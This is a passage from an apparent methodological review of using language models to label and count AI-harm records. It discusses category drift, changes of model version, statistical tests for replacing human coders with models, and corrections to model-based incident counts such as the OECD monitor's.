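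Studies of untrained people suggest that a written definition has a limited effect. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked two groups of internet users to judge messages about refugees and showed only one group a definition of hate speech. People who saw the definition partly aligned their opinions with it, but reliability stayed very low. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not isolated a definition's effect by keeping the articles, interface and annotators the same. Its own experiment does this, but for biased news coverage rather than harm. Training might make people follow definitions more closely, but these studies can't show that.

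DECO's five annotators came closest to taking the models' test, because they labelled the same 200 texts by all three criteria. Zhang, Peng and Loftin report the annotators' agreement on each criterion separately, but not how often the annotators got both labels in a pair right. On average, an annotator matched the derived label 80% of the time on intention and 92% on demonstration, leaving out texts they marked as uncertain. As a rough estimate, they would have matched both labels on about 72% of the texts even if their mistakes never fell on the same text.

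That is far above the models' scores on conflicting pairs, but it also covers the easier pairs, where both criteria give the same label. The annotators' guidelines also explained how intention and demonstration differ, and their worked examples included the question about killing a person and getting away with it, with its correct label for demonstration.

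## What happens when categories, codebooks and models change over time

Organisations that count harms for years often rewrite definitions, encounter harms they didn't anticipate when they drew up the categories, and replace the people or models that do the coding. Any of these can cause category drift, a change over time in what a category covers in practice. If a database logs 50 cases of "emotional harm" in one quarter and 80 in the next, more people may have suffered harm. The count could also have risen because someone broadened the definition, a new kind of complaint was put in the category, coders applied the label more readily as they read more cases, or a new model took over the coding.

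### Changes to the written rule

While building a filter for Reddit posts about AI harm, Rowe and colleagues noticed a recurring type of false alarm and edited the instruction to exclude posts that mentioned no AI tool and posts that only complained about account access or company policies. They made the edit before labelling the full collection, so the same instruction applied to every post. If they had made it halfway through, harm would have seemed to suddenly become rarer.

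Human coders need retraining after such an edit, and some will keep applying the old version out of habit for a while. A model receives the new text with the next item, but its labels may not change to match. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criteria for 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical questions to chatbots. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 16.8% did with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain such low figures. In the GMP experiments, models similarly flagged insults that the rules allowed.

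Labels can also change when the rule's meaning stays the same. Zhang had Claude Sonnet judge chatbots' replies using 12 prompts, and the share of DeepSeek V3's replies rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Across six chatbots, the gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 13.4 percentage points for all the prompts and 10.8 points for prompts that differed only in phrasing. Rewording a prompt could therefore change a harm count more than a change in policy would.

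### New harms in old categories

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and temporarily withdrew GPT-4o, which it retired permanently in February 2026. Both times, Reddit posts from people grieving for a chatbot companion jumped. Rowe and colleagues counted about 8,500 such posts over 18 months and found no equivalent category in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. A coder using MIT's list of 24 risk types might file them under "overreliance and unsafe use". That category would then seem to surge, even if every other form of overreliance stayed constant.

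Human coders who see twenty posts in a week that fit no category can tell their supervisor. A model that handles each post separately may choose the nearest category every time without anyone noticing the pattern. Missing categories can affect a large share of labels. When Popchanovska and colleagues expanded a taxonomy of incident responses from four categories to eight, the new categories received more than a third of the labels.

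Rowe and colleagues built their taxonomy from the posts instead of extending an existing one. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite extracted short concepts, such as "API token leaks", from summaries of 575,000 posts and merged them in batches until about 43,000 remained. It then organised the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Two researchers compared the result with MIT's list and judged that it fully covered 13 of the 24 risks, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including environmental harm. Some posts discussed the missing subjects, but there were too few to form a category. This method can find harms that experts have overlooked, but only once enough people complain about them.

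The same model then assigned the posts to categories. To check the labels, two researchers reviewed 60 posts with 129 labels, chosen to cover every category and subcategory. They judged whether all, some or none of the labels on each post were correct. They agreed with each other on 71.7% of the posts, with an AC1 of 0.645 and a kappa of 0.309. The model's precision was 89.2%, based on the verdicts they settled on after discussion.

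The reviewers only checked labels the model had already assigned, so this figure may be too high and doesn't measure what the model missed. If the model had labelled a post about companion grief only as "user frustration", a category it applied to 45% of all posts, the reviewers could have marked that post as entirely correct. The sample also has only about two labels per category, which is too few to measure the model's accuracy on any single category.

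The study does have an important strength for tracking trends, because the researchers labelled all 18 months of posts with the same model version and the same categories. A change in either therefore can't explain the jumps in companion grief.

### Coders who reinterpret the rule

People can change how they apply a rule even when its wording stays the same. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari et al., 2018), participants looked for blue dots, threatening faces or unethical requests. As these became rare, participants began to count purple dots as blue, neutral faces as threatening and innocuous requests as unethical. They did so even when Levari and colleagues warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it. Moderators on a platform that is becoming less abusive might likewise start counting milder posts as abuse, and so report less improvement than there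 was.

Drift can also occur in the opposite direction. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in visual search tasks, people usually miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Neither effect should arise in a model that labels each record separately.

Few projects measure this kind of drift in their own coders, but *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did. Two annotators labelled rhetorical contrasts in research papers, including whether they were annoying. The researchers hid 80 repeated items among the new ones, and one annotator gave the same label to 61 of them and the other to 67. The second annotator also called 5.6% of recent items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. There was no trend within either batch, so human drift isn't always gradual. Annoyance is more subjective than most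 harm categories, but in a harm database the same jump would look as if harm had nearly doubled.

Coders may also have good reasons to change their minds. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" to describe how developers grading a language model's outputs kept revising their criteria, because reading the outputs helped them work out what they wanted. The paper compares this to teachers updating a marking scheme after seeing students' common mistakes. The revised criteria may well be better, but the earlier outputs were graded by a different standard.

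Later work questions how much of this is real improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people expanded their criteria as they read outputs, but raises the possibility that they were only reacting to the particular outputs they saw. A team could test this by trying the revised criteria on a fresh sample. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) argues that people who collect criteria from examples for scoring must also compare examples with different scores to see which criteria separate them. On a scale of psychological harm, for instance, "the user was distressed" might be true at every level, so it would not help a coder tell mild harm from severe harm.

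A model's criteria do not change in this way between separate calls, but prompt writers do revise them. Those revisions at least leave a written record, while human coders may change their criteria without recording it.

### Changes of model

A model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt should apply much the same standard to the millionth record as to the first, but replacing the model may shift every label at once. The main measurements of this from 2026 come from rating tasks other than harm coding. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compares older and newer models' reviews of the same conference papers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares three pairs of open-weight models on research proposals, and *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compares two Google models' ratings of about 1,500 chatbot answers.

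| Study | Change of model | Result on the same items |
|---|---|---|
| Guo | Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Share of papers rated acceptable fell from 62% to 10% |
| Guo | Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Share of papers rated acceptable fell from 68% to 15% |
| Zhang and Yang | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores rose by a third of a standard deviation |
| Zhang and Yang | Gemma 3 to 4 | Scores fell slightly, possibly by chance |
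| Zhang and Yang | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score |
| Li | Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash | 63% to 83% of scores stayed the same, depending on the criterion |

The falls in Guo's study are so large partly because most ratings were next to the cutoff. Papers needed a 3 or 4 on a scale of 1 to 4 to count as acceptable, and in the main sample the models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. A modest shift in judgment could therefore change the outcome for many papers. The same could happen on a harm severity scale if most records are rated close to the level that counts as serious. The rankings were more stable, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two Opus versions across 57 papers. Even when told to accept roughly the top 30%, the older version accepted 92% of the papers in that test and the newer one 12%.

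Objections to a paper's novelty were also more common with the newer models, appearing in 18% of Opus 4.6's reviews and in 46% to 83% of reviews by later Claude models. If a harm tracker switched models and the new one differed in a similar way, the count in one category could grow several times over even if the incidents had not changed.

It is hard to predict whether a new model will be harsher or more lenient than the old one. Qwen became more lenient, while Opus became harsher overall but slightly more lenient in one of its four updates. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes on student essays. Severity shifted in all five, while agreement with human scorers rose in two, fell in two and was inconclusive in one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable improvement between successive releases of MiniMax, a Chinese model. A newer model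 may therefore agree less with trained coders than the old one did.

A model can also change while keeping its name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how language models chose start-ups to invest in when only the founder's name and university varied. Only one of the four models tested in September 2025 was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. It still favoured graduates of elite universities, but the effect was about four-fifths as large. Facchini also found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before they retire a model, and that they missed their own deadlines in both cases that could be checked. A team can keep its coding model fixed only by running its own copy.

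### Keeping counts comparable

The simplest remedy is to number each version of the codebook and store that number with every label, along with the exact prompt and model. Facchini recommends that providers identify the model version in every response. Analysts can then see whether a jump in a count coincides with a change in the method.

Teams that use both people and models may need to track two codebooks. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports that models labelled text better with a codebook that a model had revised, using targeted advice from experts, than with one that experts had refined for months. But a codebook written for models may be harder for people to use. If the two codebooks come to contain different rules, comparing the model's labels with those of human coders will no longer measure how well the model applies its own rules.

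A team can measure the effect of a change by having the model rescore a fixed set of human-coded records each time. Li mixed such a set into a stream of new items. Because the fixed items and their human ratings never change, a sustained shift in the model's scores on them suggests a change in the model or its prompt rather than in the new material. In simulations of the switch between Gemini models, this method detected the change in all 60 runs with 200 fixed items and frequent rescoring, but in only 4 of 60 runs with 50 items and less frequent rescoring. A stricter prompt for the same model shifted most scores further than the switch did, so it is also worth rerunning the set after editing a prompt.

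*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests tracking kappa between the model and the human consensus on a fixed set. In its example, a fall from 0.61 to 0.58 after an update is acceptable, but a fall to 0.53 triggers a warning. Zhang and Yang argue that the right response depends on what has changed. They describe a model's score for an item x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

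Here z(x) stands for the model's judgments on separate criteria, w for the weight it gives each one, b for its general leniency and g for the step that turns the total into a score. If only b changes, the order of the items stays the same and the team can convert old scores to the new scale. If w changes, some items swap places, no conversion can recover the new order, and the team has to score the old items again. If g flattens, nearly everything gets the same score and the team should not use the new model. Mistral's scores flattened in this way, although its written reasons still differed sensibly between proposals.

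Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls are enough to tell these cases apart. The test items should come from the team's own material, because the Mistral model that failed on research proposals could still separate good computer code from bad.

A fixed test set can't reveal new kinds of harm, because it contains only old ones. When the rule changes, people also need to recode the set under the new rule. Keeping the set private is safer. Guo found that Opus 5.5 could name the first author for 27 published papers from their titles alone, so a model might also have seen the answers to a published test.

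To catch new harms, a taxonomy needs an "other" category whose contents people read regularly. The number of records in that category is by itself a poor guide to new harms. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), which covers Bengali social media posts, models put far too many posts in "Other" that people had given a specific topic. The classifier behind the OWASP ranking may have had the opposite problem, never using its out-of-scope label. Reading a sample from the ordinary categories too would help find new harms that a model has misfiled.

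After a major change, recoding the old records, as MIT plans to do, puts the whole series on one standard. Models have a clear advantage over people in this work. Building the final Reddit taxonomy and assigning all 575,000 posts to it cost $127 in model fees. But recoding can spread a new model's mistakes to every past year, so teams should keep the old labels and, before the provider retires the old model, have both models code the same records for a while.

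## What a comparison must show before a model can replace a coder

Agreeing with the human consensus as often as two people agree with each other doesn't show that a model is as good as people, although many studies conclude that it does. Suppose two coders label records as harmful or harmless, each is right on 80% of records, and their errors are independent. They give the same label when both are right (64% of records) or both are wrong (4%), so they agree on 68%. A model that is right on 75% of records will match a correct consensus on 75% of them. Its agreement rate is seven points higher than the coders', even though it is less accurate than either of them.

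The gap arises because two coders can disagree when either one makes a mistake, while a model disagrees with a correct consensus only when the model is wrong. Kappa doesn't remove the gap, since it would be 0.36 between the coders and 0.50 between the model and the consensus.

### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison scores the model and each human coder against the same labels. The table shows how often each of them would agree with three possible standards in this example.

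| Standard | Person who is right 80% of the time | Model that is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One other coder | 68% | 65% |
| Majority of three other coders | 74% | 70% |
| Correct consensus | 80% | 75% |

The model does worse than the coder on all three. The MIT pilot scored its models against a consensus and its reviewers against each other, so it did not compare the two against the same standard.

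Each coder must also be scored against a consensus that excludes their own vote. If three coders are each right 80% of the time, each matches the majority on 84% of records, partly because their own vote helped to form it. An equally accurate model would match that majority on only 74%. Including each coder's own vote therefore biases the comparison against the model.

Even a like-for-like comparison measures closeness to the group, not accuracy, so a model still gains by sharing the coders' mistakes.

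### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the like-for-like comparison into a formal test, which works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model label a random sample of records.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each record, they calculate what share of the remaining people agree with the model, and what share agree with the person they set aside.
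3. They count the records on which the model does at least as well as that person, and those on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. They subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's percentage because people cost more, and test whether the model's percentage is significantly higher than the result.
5. They repeat this for every person and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

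For example, suppose the model and one coder tie on 70 of 100 records, the model is closer to the other coders on 12, and the coder is closer on 18. Ties count for both, so the model scores 82% and the coder 88%. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With an ε of 0.2, the model has to beat 68%, and it does so easily. With an ε of 0.1, it has to beat 78%, and 82% is not significantly higher on a sample of this size. With these results, the model could therefore replace an expert but not a crowdworker.

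Calderon and colleagues reason that experts are expensive, so replacing them saves more money and justifies a larger loss. This seems doubtful for harm coding, since projects often pay for experts because mistakes can have serious consequences. They do list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons for choosing a different ε, and they suggest requiring more wins when the stakes are high. In their experiments, almost every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3. A project should therefore choose and justify ε before it sees the results.

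Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten collections with six models, including GPT-4o. On nine of the collections, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. But results varied between questions within a collection. One collection has ten questions about replies to queer teenagers who had asked for support. Every model passed on whether the reply was sensitive, but every model failed on four of the other questions. A comparison using a harm taxonomy likewise needs to report a result for each category, because a model can pass overall while failing on several categories.

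### Why rare harms can defeat the test

Because the basic test gives a model credit for ties, a model can pass without finding any cases of a rare category. Suppose 5 of 100 reports are harmful and three coders label all 100 correctly. A model that calls every report harmless ties with each coder on 95 reports and does worse on 5, so it scores 95% to each coder's 100%. With an ε of 0.1, the model passes because its score is significantly higher than 90%.

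Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In one of their datasets, which rates how consistent summaries are with their source text, 89% of the ratings are 5 out of 5, and they note that a model that always answered 5 would pass. Their remedy is to weight each record by the inverse of its category's frequency. In the earlier example, the harmful reports together would then count as much as the harmless ones, and the model would score 50% and fail.

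Weighting can't make up for a shortage of harmful records, though. Five of the 100 reports carry half the total weight, so by Calderon and colleagues' formula the sample is only as informative as about 19 equally weighted reports. A test of a rare category therefore needs more harmful records.

### When each record has different coders

The alternative annotator test also requires the same people to label many of the same records, which large projects often can't arrange. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, dropped this requirement. They draw three human labels for each record, replace one at random with the model's label, and compare alpha before and after. With their recommended setting, the largest acceptable fall in alpha is

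margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

If alpha among people is 0.60, the mixed group's alpha must be at least 0.56. The researchers repeat the calculation on many random resamples of the records, and the model passes if the drop in alpha stays within the margin in at least 95% of them.

When models reasoned step by step, they passed in 71 of 201 model-collection pairs across 20 collections. No model passed on a hate speech collection where agreement among people, measured by alpha, was 0.53. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on a collection of abusive messages to chatbots, where people agreed more. Passing on one kind of abuse is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

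The choice of test can also change the result. On the DICES chatbot conversations, 9 of 11 models passed the alternative annotator test with an ε of 0.1, but only 4 passed AltRA-Test. When Omar and colleagues also required a model to pass within each of 13 demographic groups of raters, only one of those four passed. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

DICES has no correct answers, so it can't show which test was right. Omar and colleagues checked their method on images with known labels, using 45 combinations of model and prompting method. Eight of the 9 combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed their test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but people labelled those images with 94% accuracy, and few harm categories are as clear.

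### Untrained coders as the baseline

Even a fair test can't show how a model compares with trained coders if the people in it were untrained. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* makes one of the broadest claims that models and people are interchangeable. The researchers took yes-or-no coding tasks, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning, from 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each. Thirteen models and three people coded all the texts from the same instructions. The human coders were the researchers themselves, all PhD students in political science.

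The table gives average alpha for the seven tasks where the students agreed most and the seven where they agreed least. It leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse.

| Tasks | Between students | Between a model and the students |
|---|---|---|
| Higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models also had trouble with the same texts as the students. On the first group of tasks, a model agreed with one student about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, and 66% when they did not. The researchers conclude that ambiguous texts and instructions cause much of the disagreement, and that the model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a person.

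That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't show that models can replace trained coders. The students had no training, pilot coding or discussion of difficult cases. The researchers left these out because they would have given the students information that the models lacked. They say their baseline probably understates what a trained team would achieve, and that the study does not compare models with trained expert coders. They also reconstructed the codebooks from published articles with a model's help, so the codebooks may have lacked rules that the original teams used.

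One follow-up suggests how much such rules matter. The researchers rewrote the codebook for a task about foreign adversaries' domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students, although two small models got worse. Clearer instructions could therefore have prevented much of the original disagreement, and a comparison using the first codebook would have held the models to a needlessly low standard.

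Other checks are more favourable to the researchers. On two tasks with original codebooks, the students agreed with each other about as well as the original coders had (alpha of 0.51 against 0.45, and 0.55 against 0.56). The task closest to harm coding was sorting reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels more than the students did (alphas of 0.64 and 0.67, against an average of 0.46). The models may be better than untrained graduates at applying a detailed codebook. But the data has only one original label per report, so we cannot tell how well a second trained coder would have done.

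The study also had 165 crowdworkers code some of the texts, and they agreed with the students much less than the models did.

### No significant difference is not equivalence

If a model matches the reference on eight of ten records, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so ten records are too few to distinguish an excellent coder from a poor one.

Small samples also make it easy to find "no significant difference". Suppose researchers score a model and a coder on 50 records. Only the coder is right on 10 of them, and only the model is right on 5. The coder is ahead by 10 percentage points, but a standard test gives a p-value of 0.30, so the difference isn't significant. The data are compatible with anything from a model that is 5 points better to one that is 25 points worse. With the same percentages in a larger sample, the difference would probably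 be significant.

*Observational Equivalence* partly relies on this kind of finding. It defends the students as a baseline by reporting no significant evidence that they disagreed more with earlier coders than with each other. The estimated differences were close to zero on most of the tasks the researchers checked, which gives the baseline some support, but the lack of significance adds little. The main comparison also sets no limit on how large a gap would still count as equivalence.

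To show that a model is good enough, researchers must first choose the largest loss in performance they would accept, then show that the true loss is probably smaller. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and both of the replacement tests above take this form. An equivalence test also requires that the model isn't much better than people. Researchers who only want accurate labels have no reason to reject a better model. An equivalence test makes sense when disagreement between human coders is informative, because a model that makes the labels more uniform would hide that disagreement.

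The number of records needed depends heavily on how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. Suppose a model and a coder are equally accurate overall, but on 30% of records one is right and the other is wrong. To have an 80% chance of showing that the model is at most ten percentage points less accurate, researchers need about 190 records. For a limit of five points, they need about 740.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that 50 to 100 records are usually enough, but in their experiments an ε of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150. Omar and colleagues recommend about 100 for AltRA-Test. Yes-or-no labels need more, because with 200 records only 82% of simulated models that were better than people passed, compared with at least 98% when there were four or more categories. The equivalence version of AltRA-Test is far more demanding. Models exactly as accurate as people passed it 7% of the time with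 100 records and 52% with 300.

### Prompts and labels that spoil the test

A large sample doesn't help if the researchers used it to write the prompt. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 50 records, and each prompt would label 75% of new records correctly. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best one would score about 85% on those 50 records by luck. Real prompts share many errors, so the best score is usually inflated by less than this, but the inflation grows as the sample shrinks. MIT's revised prompts had this problem, since the team wrote and tested them on the same ten incidents.

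Omar and colleagues' results show a milder version of this problem. Passes rose from 71 to 95 of 201 when they counted a model as passing if any of up to five prompting methods passed. That is a reasonable way to find out what models can do, but a team that picked its prompt this way would need to test it again on different records. The usual solution is to set aside some human-coded records and use them only once, after deciding on the model, prompt and acceptable loss.

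Reference labels are also unreliable if a model helped to make them. Suppose a model labels 75% of records correctly and a reviewer then corrects only half of its mistakes. The model will match the corrected labels on 87.5% of records. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) cites experimental evidence that model suggestions change the labels people choose on subjective tasks, and that evaluating models against those labels can make the models look better. People should therefore code the test records before they see any model's answer. Online workers may also consult a chatbot on their own, so *Observational Equivalence* disabled copying and pasting in its crowdworker study.

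The reference labels in Haman's own benchmark come from models. The benchmark contains 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research, in five categories, including praise and sarcasm. Haman kept a label only when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all agreed on it, then personally checked the final labels. The best cheap models matched these labels 97% to 99% of the time.

The unanimity rule removes most of the posts that are hard for models. If a model is right on 95% of easy posts and 60% of hard ones, and 30% of posts are hard, its overall accuracy is 84.5%. On a benchmark with only the easy posts, its accuracy would be 95%. Haman acknowledges that the results apply to clearly classifiable cases, not borderline ones. The benchmark is useful for finding cheap models that match expensive ones, but it can't show whether either could replace a trained coder.

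### When a weak baseline or a stable error is acceptable

One objection is that this standard is unrealistic. If careful people barely agree, there is no dependable human performance for a model to fall short of. The practical alternative to a model may also be one tired coder, or no coding at all. *Observational Equivalence* similarly argues that label quality gives little reason to prefer attentive people.

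This argument is strong only after a team has tried to improve the human coding. As the rewritten codebook showed, low agreement can come from poor instructions. If agreement stays low after the instructions are clarified and the coders are trained, a model that matches the coders may be an acceptable substitute, but its labels won't measure the category any better than theirs did. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model giving random labels never passed their test when alpha among the human coders was above 0.1, but passed 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which is still very low for a harm count that anyone intends to act on.

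A developer could also make a model look good by recruiting poor coders as the baseline. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well their coders agreed and to use a smaller ε when agreement is low. If only one expert is available, they suggest comparing both the model and several less expert people with that expert. A project could use this design to test whether a model matches a clinician's judgment of harm more closely than the project's trained coders do.

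When a text really does support two readings, it may be better to report a range. *Observational Equivalence* proposes counting every ambiguous text first as a "no" and then as a "yes". If 120 of 1,000 reports are clearly harmful and 80 are ambiguous, the share of harmful reports is between 12% and 20%. The range shows the uncertainty, but it becomes too wide to be useful if most reports are ambiguous.

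Another argument for models is that a stable error can be preferable to an erratic one. Suppose a model always flags 90% of harmful records and 5% of harmless ones. If the true share of harmful records rises from 10% to 20%, the share the model flags rises from 13.5% to 22%. Both figures are too high, but they show the increase, and a team that knows the error rates can correct them. Suppose human coders also flag 90% of harmful records, but their false-positive rate drifts from 2% to 8%. The share they flag would rise from 10.8% to 16.2% even if the true share stayed at 10%.

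The argument therefore holds for trends in large collections, provided the model, prompt and kind of material stay the same and someone has measured the error rates on a sample. It fails when the errors differ between the groups or periods being compared. Haman's review cites an interview study in which a model's coding errors were related to the characteristics of the people interviewed. If a model similarly misses harm described in a particular dialect, it will miss it every time, and collecting more records will not correct the comparison.

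Consistency also helps little when every record matters. If two people each find 80% of dangerous messages and their misses are independent, they will find 96% between them. A perfectly consistent model that finds 80% will find the same 80% every time it reads the messages.

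## Using model labels to sort oversight data

Oversight data are the user reports, incident reports, test outputs and conversation logs that organisations collect to watch for harm. People can read only a small share of these records, and a model that can't replace a trained coder may still help select which ones the coder reads. Organisations use model labels on these records in three ways, and mistakes have different consequences in each.

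In triage, teams use the labels to choose which records people read, and in what order. A false alarm takes a little of a reader's time, and the reader can correct it. A miss is worse, because nobody opens the record or learns of the mistake. When a team uses labels to count records, single mistakes matter less, since false alarms and misses partly cancel out and a team that knows the error rates can correct the total. The main danger is an error rate that differs between the groups or periods the team wants to compare. Some organisations also act on a label without review, for example by removing a post or suspending an account. Each false alarm then penalises a particular person, even if the model is accurate on average.

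### The OECD's incident monitor

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a catalogue of AI incidents that relies on models to filter and count them. A news service groups articles about the same happening into an "event", and the monitor takes in about 1,000 AI-related events a day. GPT-4o mini discards those that seem irrelevant. GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, in which an AI system led to actual harm; hazards, in which it plausibly could; and unrelated events. The models then classify each article in an event the same way, and the event gets the most common label.

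Another model, o3-mini, writes the summary and fills in details such as the type and severity of harm. It also decides whether the event belongs with any of the ten most similar entries already in the catalogue. The published method includes no human check of the labels and gives no figures for agreement with human coders.

The OECD reports around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. By either figure, at least 97% of the events are irrelevant, so even a 1% false-positive rate would make the models add about ten false entries a day.

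The catalogue also has two known counting errors. The monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as a separate event. A death that leads to a lawsuit a year later can therefore count twice. The filter lets through what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, such as a feature article about the dangers of chatbots in general.

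These faults can distort a measured trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Someone who used the raw matches would have reported a nearly tenfold rise from only four individual cases.

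The monitor also switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024, so differences between its 2024 and 2025 data may partly reflect the new method. The OECD is relabelling the older entries to make them comparable with the newer ones.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the same data to track how coverage shifts among 14 themes. Proportions are safer to use than totals, because a fault that inflates every theme equally doesn't change each theme's share. But the four-day limit probably inflates some themes more than others. Stories that stay in the news for months, such as deaths that lead to lawsuits, will produce more duplicates than stories about a deepfake that people forget within a week.

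Researchers can correct some of these errors before counting incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pooled the OECD's records with those of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. A model first screened out OECD events with no actual harm reported. A model then judged whether records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other described the same incident. Two further runs checked every match without access to the first result, and the majority result was final. This should catch many duplicates that the four-day limit creates, though a lawsuit filed a year later could still be counted as a separate incident unless the records share an article or an identifier.

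### Sorting a million posts

For ModerationBench, two trained coders labelled a set of random Bluesky posts, which can be used to test how a filter of this kind performs on ordinary material. About 2.7% of the posts were unsafe, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. The table applies those rates to a million posts. The right-hand column assumes that unsafe posts are a tenth as common and that the model still catches 67% of them and wrongly flags 1.5% of safe posts.

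| | 2.7% harmful | 0.27% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 27,000 | 2,700 |
| Posts the model flags | 32,900 | 17,000 |
| Flags that are wrong | 14,800 | 15,200 |
| Harmful posts the model misses | 8,900 | 890 |
| Precision | 55% | 11% |

The model's labels are useful for triage even in the right-hand column. A person reading random posts would find about one harmful post in every 400, compared with about 11 in every 100 flagged posts. In the left-hand column, reading the flagged posts at half a minute each would take about 270 hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours for all million posts. At the costs Majumdar and colleagues report for their most detailed prompts, running the model would cost roughly $12,000.

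The same labels are a poor basis for automatic action. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of models as content moderators, weighs the two kinds of error with a simple formula:

cost per record = (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate + prevalence × λ × miss rate

Here λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the model in the left-hand column has an average loss of 0.024 per post, compared with 0.027 for a program that never flags anything, so the model is barely worth using. When harm is ten times rarer, the model's loss is about six times that of flagging nothing. But if a false alarm takes only half a minute to read, a miss may be hundreds of times worse, in which case the model is clearly worthwhile in both columns.

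All these figures are uncertain because the sample contained only 27 unsafe posts, of which Gemini found 18. The 95% confidence interval for recall is about 0.48 to 0.81, so the number of missed posts in the left-hand column could be from 5,000 to 14,000. The precision estimate is based on 33 flags, and its interval is about 0.38 to 0.70.

A platform that wants to act automatically can require stronger evidence before flagging a post, as Bluesky does with its own system. That system raised no false alarms on the 1,000 random posts, but it flagged only about six of them, so the result is weak evidence that its false alarms are rare.

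### Correcting a count

The model in the left-hand column flags 3.3% of posts when 2.7% are harmful. Lee, Zeng and colleagues correct for such errors in LLM judges with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged rate and divides the result by recall minus the false-positive rate. With the rates above, this gives (0.0329 − 0.0152) / (0.67 − 0.0152), or 2.7%. The formula necessarily recovers the true rate here because the error rates come from the same posts, so it is more useful on new ones. If the model flagged 5% of posts the following month, the corrected rate would be 5.3%.

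The correction depends heavily on the false-positive rate when harm is rare. ModerationBench's sample is compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.9% to 2.5%, which would give a corrected rate between 3.6% (at 0.9%) and 1.2% (at 2.5%). If the model flagged only 1% of posts in a quiet month, the formula would give a negative rate, a sign that the false-positive rate has changed or that the original estimate was off.

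Lambros and Wilson had to make this kind of correction for each of the 20 categories in their study of security incidents. They used a statistical model that treats each count as a noisy measurement and includes the uncertainty about precision and recall in the result. The uncertainty was so large that most categories could occupy any of ten or more places in the ranking, and prompt injection could be anywhere from 4th to 18th.

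Lambros and Wilson had no measured recall on the news reports for 16 of the 20 categories, so they started by assuming it was about 1%. That assumption implies roughly a hundred real cases for every one the classifiers found, and the data did little to confirm or correct it. Adjusting for recall also can't produce a count for a category that a classifier never used, such as out-of-scope incidents.

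### Combining model labels with a human-coded sample

A safer approach is to have people code a random sample of the same records that the team wants to count. The error rates then come from the right material by design. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in one step:

estimated rate = share of all records that the model flags + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

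Harmful counts as 1 and harmless as 0, so each miss adds 1 to the total and each false alarm subtracts 1. If people coded 10,000 random posts from the million, they would find about 89 misses and 148 false alarms, a difference of −0.6 percentage points. The estimate is therefore 3.3% − 0.6% = 2.7%.

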